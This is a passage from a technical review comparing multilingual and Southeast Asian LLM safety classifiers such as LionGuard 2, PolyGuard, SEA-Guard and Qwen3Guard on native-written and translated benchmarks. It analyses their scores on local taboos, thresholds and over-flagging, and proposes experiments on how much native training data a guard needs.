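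Six sample comments in *LionGuard* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, illustrate what a classifier can learn from local data. LionGuard caught the three that depended on local slang or abbreviations. The three other systems shown all missed one of these, an insult based on "CECA", the name of a trade agreement with India. LionGuard missed the three comments in more ordinary English, including one that called immigrants leeches, but at least one other system caught each of them. Because the authors picked the examples, they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that a local classifier works best alongside a general one.

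The successor, *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), uses a lighter method than LoRA. It keeps a pretrained OpenAI embedding model frozen and trains only a small classifier on the safety examples. The classifier predicts ordered levels of severity from each text's embedding. It runs on a CPU and can be retrained in under two minutes, so a moderation team could add new slang as soon as it appears. Across 17 Singaporean and English datasets, LionGuard 2 had a higher F1 than the commercial and open systems in the comparison.

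This design's weakness is that the small classifier can use only what the embedding captures. LionGuard 2 is meant to cover English, Malay and Tamil, but on general prompts in Tasawong and colleagues' test, its AUPRC was 85.6 in English, 78.6 in Malay and 64.0 in Tamil, where chance is about 50. More Tamil examples may not help much if the embedding places harmful and harmless Tamil requests close together. A LoRA adapter could change how the model represents these requests, which may be why adapters did better than a new output layer alone in the LoRA-Guard experiments.

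Local training data also has to cover the specific local harms the classifier is meant to detect. LionGuard 2 scored 32.1 on English prompts asking for content that breaks Singapore's own taboos, while Llama-Guard-3-8B, which has no special training for Singapore, scored 44.4. A dataset can teach a classifier to recognise abusive Singlish without teaching it to recognise content that offends people in Singapore, so these seem to be separate skills.

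### The missing experiment

The studies cover very different amounts of data, but each one also uses a different kind.

| Examples per language | Source | Kind of data | Best-supported finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,480 | SEALGuard | translated | enough to learn familiar harms, on a test that may be easy |
| 4,000 to 29,095 | Alderete and colleagues | human-labelled English | most of the gain comes by 4,000 |
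| roughly 25,000 to 40,000 | IndicGuard and CultureGuard | translated, some culturally adapted | translation helps a lot, adaptation little |
| 200,000 to 1,000,000 | SEA-Guard | generated for the region | no steady gain up to 600,000, then a gain at one million |

None of these studies varies the number of examples written by native speakers, so they can't show how many a guard needs to learn local norms. The range from a few hundred to tens of thousands matters most in practice, because people could realistically write that many.

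A direct test would fine-tune one backbone with one LoRA set-up on the same translated safety data, plus 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 or 30,000 natively written examples. Researchers would need to keep the number of updates equal, tune the learning rate at each size and repeat every run. People who did not write the training examples should write the test prompts, which should cover both general and regional harms. A parallel series with generated examples would show how many of them it takes to match one written by a person.

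Training the guard would cost much less than writing the examples. Tasawong and colleagues paid their reviewers $18 an hour. If each example took five minutes to write and check, 3,000 would cost $4,500 per language and 30,000 would cost $45,000. Many university groups could afford the smaller set. If the guard kept improving well beyond 3,000 examples, most languages would have to rely on generated data, which is still risky, as the Burmese examples show.

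## Outside tests on prompts written by native speakers

A safety classifier trained on translations can look better than it is when the test is also translated, because local taboos, slang and mixed-language messages are rare in both the training data and the test. When both come from the same dataset, they also share topics and style.

Kumar and colleagues compared three versions of their LoRA-trained guard, PolyGuard. They trained one on translations of WildGuardMix, an English dataset, one on real conversations between people and chatbots, and one on both. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter guard.

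| Training data | F1 on translated WildGuardMix prompts and responses | F1 on four other multilingual datasets | Recall on eight sets of harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

The guard trained on translations led by 20 points on the translated test but had no lead on the other datasets. Much of this is probably because its training data came from the same source as the translated test, but the two kinds of training data also differed in size (1.47 million translated examples and 0.43 million real ones) and in the harms they covered.

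Poor translation seems to be a smaller problem here. When people labelled a sample of the English texts and their translations, the majority labels agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94.

### How SEA-SafeguardBench was made

Tasawong and colleagues released SEA-SafeguardBench in December 2025 and published the final version in July 2026. It covers Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tagalog, Vietnamese and, for Singapore, Tamil. Every prompt also has an English version, so testers can change the language without changing the content. The benchmark has three parts.

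| Part | Origin of the prompts | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 600 items from three English safety datasets, machine-translated and then corrected by fluent speakers | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| In-the-wild | local topics and prompts written by native speakers | 6,020 | none |
| Content generation | templates filled with local taboos, then translated by professionals | 3,010 | 3,010 |

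Only the in-the-wild part consists of prompts that native speakers wrote themselves. They proposed 1,338 topics from their own countries and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them in English and the local language. One prompt is a question about where to see a show by Thai ladyboys in Chonburi, a Thai province. Because safe and unsafe prompts share topics, a guard can't separate them by topic alone. In SEALGuard's test, safe and unsafe prompts come from different datasets, so a guard may be able to do so.

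For the content-generation part, the researchers collected 120 things that people should not do in each country. They used three templates to turn each one into a request to encourage the behaviour, give instructions for it, or misleadingly present it as the right thing to do. One prompt, for example, requests a blog post in favour of bringing non-halal food into mostly Muslim communities in Indonesia.

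This produced 360 prompts per country, of which the researchers kept 215 after dropping those that had drifted off topic or that the language model refused to answer. Dropping the refused prompts probably removed some of the most obviously harmful requests, which would make this part harder for guards.

Four annotators labelled each prompt and response in the content-generation part. Items without a clear majority were labelled "sensitive", a category meant for content that only some people consider acceptable, such as criticism of the Thai royal family. For scoring, Tasawong and colleagues count sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful.

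### Local topics and local taboos

The table gives AUPRC on prompts, first for English and then averaged over the seven regional languages. The last row comes from the later paper on SEA-Guard.

| Model | General | In-the-wild | Content generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 0.5B (Qwen) | 91.3 / 75.8 | 97.5 / 82.6 | 40.8 / 32.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B (Qwen) | 92.2 / 85.2 | 98.6 / 94.9 | 53.8 / 41.0 |
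| PolyGuard 8B (Ministral) | 93.0 / 88.3 | 98.2 / 95.4 | 53.3 / 42.0 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 93.9 / 90.4 | 97.3 / 95.7 | 56.7 / 47.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 / 90.6 | 96.3 / 95.3 | 55.0 / 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no guard training | 89.8 / 83.8 | 95.1 / 89.4 | 60.3 / 49.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, no guard training | 89.3 / 87.5 | 98.0 / 97.0 | 65.8 / 65.3 |
| SEA-Guard-12B | 95.9 / 93.6 | 99.5 / 99.0 | 59.7 / 61.7 |

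The 7B PolyGuard scored 94.9 on in-the-wild prompts in the regional languages, although Thai was the only one of them in its safety training. It could therefore judge natively written prompts in languages missing from its safety training, even though its LoRA training used translations. The benchmark has no score for the backbone without this safety training, so we can't tell how much the training contributed.

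On content-generation prompts, the same guard scored 41.0. It scored 53.8 on the English versions, so language explains only part of the drop. Across all the models, switching from English to the regional languages lowered scores by 5 to 6 points on average in each part. Moving from in-the-wild to content-generation prompts lowered them by about 36 points, both in English and in the regional languages.

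The guards in the table scored higher on the in-the-wild prompts than on the corrected translations, so native writing alone did not make the prompts hard. Someone asked to write an unsafe prompt about a festival may well choose an obvious harm, such as a request for a weapon, which a guard can recognise without knowing the festival. Prompts are harder to classify when the label depends on a local norm.

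The content-generation part has a smaller share of harmful prompts, which accounts for some of the drop in AUPRC. If a guard has 95 percent precision when half the prompts are harmful, its precision would be about 86 percent with the same error rates when only a quarter are harmful. That 9-point fall is far smaller than PolyGuard's 54-point drop.

General safety training doesn't seem to teach these norms. Meta built Llama-Guard-3-8B from Llama 3.1 8B. The guard beats the chat version of that model by more than 6 points on general and in-the-wild prompts in the regional languages, but scores 2.5 points lower on content-generation prompts.

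The pattern was different for content-generation responses in the regional languages, where Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 64.8 and the chat model 45.5. Safety training may help a guard detect harm when an answer states it explicitly, but the prompt and response tasks also treat sensitive items differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### SEA-Guard on its developers' benchmark

The same five researchers made SEA-Guard-12B and the benchmark on which it scored 99.0 for in-the-wild prompts and 61.7 for content-generation prompts, so these scores don't come from an outside test. The researchers also generated the guard's training data for the same region that the benchmark covers. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it gave SEA-Guard an advantage over the other guards.

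Even so, some larger models score close to or above SEA-Guard on taboos. ShieldGemma 27B, Google's largest guard in the comparison, scored 59.4 in the regional languages, only 2.3 points below SEA-Guard. Gemma 3 27B, which had no guard training, scored 65.3. That score comes from the benchmark paper, however, and the two papers' content-generation prompt scores for the same guards differ by up to 3.4 points. Differences in set-up could therefore explain SEA-Guard's deficit against Gemma in the regional languages, but its 6-point deficit in English is harder to explain that way.

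SEA-Guard is stronger on content-generation responses, scoring 73.2 in the regional languages compared with 63.9 for Gemma 3 27B. But response scores can depend heavily on the set-up. For example, PolyGuard-Ministral's AUPRC on general English responses is 87.5 in the benchmark paper and 68.8 in the paper on SEA-Guard.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to consider the country's cultural norms. In the regional languages, it raised the content-generation prompt score by 7.3 points, to about 72, for Gemma-SEA-LION, a 27-billion-parameter model with extra training on Southeast Asian text. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 2.7 points and GPT-4o's by 1.5. An instruction can help a model use regional knowledge it already has, but can't supply missing knowledge. A builder whose backbone already has that knowledge should try an instruction before collecting training data.

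### Llama Guard's low recall on translated prompts

In Shan and Yang's test, Llama-Guard-3-8B caught only about half of the translated unsafe prompts. On a translated dataset that Tasawong and colleagues call SEALS, it had an AUPRC of 90.8 in English and 81.8 in the regional languages. If both tests used the same data, the guard ranked prompts much better than its low recall would imply, and a lower threshold would catch many of the unsafe prompts it missed.

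The two papers describe the data differently. Shan and Yang say they built their benchmark, SEALSBench, from Alpaca, BeaverTails and four other datasets. Tasawong and colleagues describe SEALS as a translation of WildGuardMix, though they cite Shan and Yang's paper for it. They also say that no benchmarks exist for Khmer and Lao, although SEALSBench includes both.

The scores fit Shan and Yang's account better. ShieldGemma 9B had an AUPRC of 98.6 on the English part of SEALS, but 85.0 on SEA-SafeguardBench's general English prompts, a third of which come from WildGuardMix. A near-perfect score is more likely when the safe prompts are everyday Alpaca instructions, so the citation is probably right and the description is probably wrong.

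The threshold can't explain the whole drop, because AUPRC also fell by 9 points outside English. PolyGuard-Ministral's AUPRC fell further, from 97.3 to 80.8. SEALGuard doesn't appear in the published results for either SEALS or SEA-SafeguardBench, so its F1 of 98 still comes only from its developers' own test.

### The same guards on two multilingual tests

*SingGuard* (2026), by Bai, He and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group, compares guards on PolyGuardPrompts, which is the translated WildGuardMix test, and RTP-LX, which contains toxic prompts collected in many languages. The table's last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

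| Guard | F1 on PolyGuardPrompts | F1 on RTP-LX | Recall on RTP-LX | Harmless RTP-LX prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.3 | 45.0 | 29% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 76.9 | 55.2 | 39% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, "controversial" counted as safe | 84.1 | 52.0 | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 87.8 | 86.4 | 83% | 29% |
| Granite Guardian | 79.9 | 87.5 | 93% | 61% |
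| SingGuard-8B | 88.0 | 89.4 | 86% | 19% |
| Flagging every prompt | 60 | 86 | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports that many guards lose 15 to 35 points on RTP-LX. In its table, three open guards lose 22 to 32 points and GPT-5.1, a general model, loses 17, while several others lose little or improve.

Qwen3Guard's two rows come from the same weights. Counting "controversial" prompts as unsafe raised its F1 on RTP-LX from 52.0 to 86.4, so most of its apparent failure was due to the cutoff for "unsafe". Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard may have a similar problem, since nearly everything they flagged was harmful, but the paper doesn't report the threshold-free scores needed to check this.

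High F1 scores on RTP-LX need to be interpreted as carefully as low ones. About 75 percent of the prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score 86. Granite Guardian, an IBM guard, scored 87.5 while flagging most of the harmless prompts. The response test is even less informative, because about 95 percent of the responses are harmful. Granite Guardian had the highest F1 on that test, 97.3, by flagging practically all the responses.

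SingGuard's lead also comes from its developers' own tests. When a dataset has a training portion, they could train on it and evaluate on the test portion, so some of the test material may have resembled the guard's training data.

This comparison doesn't include PolyGuard. In Kumar and colleagues' own evaluation, the version built on Ministral 8B had an F1 of 86.0 on PolyGuardPrompts and 79.6 on the non-English part of RTP-LX. The half-billion-parameter version's score dropped more, from 83.8 to 71.6. The team suggests that RTP-LX was harder for guards trained on longer text because its prompts are shorter.

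### Hate speech without slurs in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3Guard performed close to chance in Hindi written in Latin letters. They also tested PolyGuard and a smaller Qwen3Guard. Native-speaking experts had written or validated the test cases, which came from HateCheck and its multilingual version. In each language, every guard judged 138 to 145 hateful statements and at least 418 harmless look-alikes, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

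The table groups the nine languages where the guards did best: English, Mandarin, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German, Portuguese, French and Polish.

| Guard and measure | Nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B, harmless flagged | 59–65% | 69% | 57% |
| PolyGuard 7B, hate missed | 1–6% | 16% | 40% |
| PolyGuard 7B, ROC-AUC | 0.77–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | 23–31% | 29% | 20% |
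| Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | 9–24% | 63% | 77% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, ROC-AUC | 0.77–0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, ROC-AUC | 0.59–0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard ranked the cases about equally well, each averaging 0.81 across the nine languages. But PolyGuard flagged far more cases, so it missed less hate and would have looked much better on a test of recall alone, though it also flagged more harmless speech.

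Both guards were close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. PolyGuard was trained on translated data in Arabic and Hindi, so including a language in training did not ensure good results on native text. Standard Hindi translations use the Devanagari script, while the test uses Latin letters, as many people do online. This mismatch is a likely explanation for the Hindi result, but it can't explain the Arabic one.

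Native speakers separated the same cases far better than the guards, except in French. Individual annotators had a balanced accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, which can be compared with the guards' ROC-AUC because the two measures are equal for a yes-or-no decision. In French, annotators scored only 0.70 and all three guards did about as well or better, apparently because many of the harmless cases are debatable.

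A larger model helped mainly in languages where the small one already worked. Increasing Qwen3Guard from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its average ROC-AUC across the nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but its Arabic score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and its Hindi score did not improve.

Comparing the best and worst of eleven languages exaggerates differences, because chance alone would produce some gap. The researchers estimated that gap by shuffling results between languages. PolyGuard's miss rates differed by 39 points between the best and worst languages, compared with 13 expected by chance. Its false-alarm rates differed by 12 points, about what chance would give. The evidence that protection varies by language is therefore much stronger than the evidence that over-refusal does.

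The test has only about 20 sentence templates for implicit hate in each language. The cases also differ between languages, so they may be harder in some languages than in others. None of the eleven languages is really short of digital text, so the results are weak evidence about Burmese or Khmer, where the problem could well be worse.

### LoRA and the training data

PolyGuard is the clearest example of a LoRA-trained guard in these outside tests. SEALGuard, CultureGuard and IndicGuard appear in none of them. LionGuard 2 doesn't use LoRA, and SEA-Guard apparently doesn't either.

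PolyGuard's low scores on local taboos are weak evidence against LoRA, because Llama-Guard-3-8B and Qwen3Guard also scored below 50 on them in the regional languages. PolyGuard's high scores on in-the-wild prompts do not show that LoRA works better than other methods, because the guards differ in backbone, training languages, labels and safety policy as well as training method.

The other differences have large effects. Among the Qwen-based PolyGuards, the 7B backbone scored 12 points higher than the 0.5B one on in-the-wild prompts in the regional languages. Changing the training data moved the 7B guard's score on the translated test by 20 points. Alderete and colleagues found gaps of 2 to 3 points between LoRA and full fine-tuning before tuning the learning rate, and a gap of that size would be impossible to detect here.

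Researchers could separate the effect of LoRA from that of the training data by fully fine-tuning PolyGuard's Qwen backbone on PolyGuard's training data and testing it on SEA-SafeguardBench alongside the LoRA version and the original backbone. Comparing the fine-tuned models with the original backbone would also show whether safety training made the model worse at recognising local taboos.
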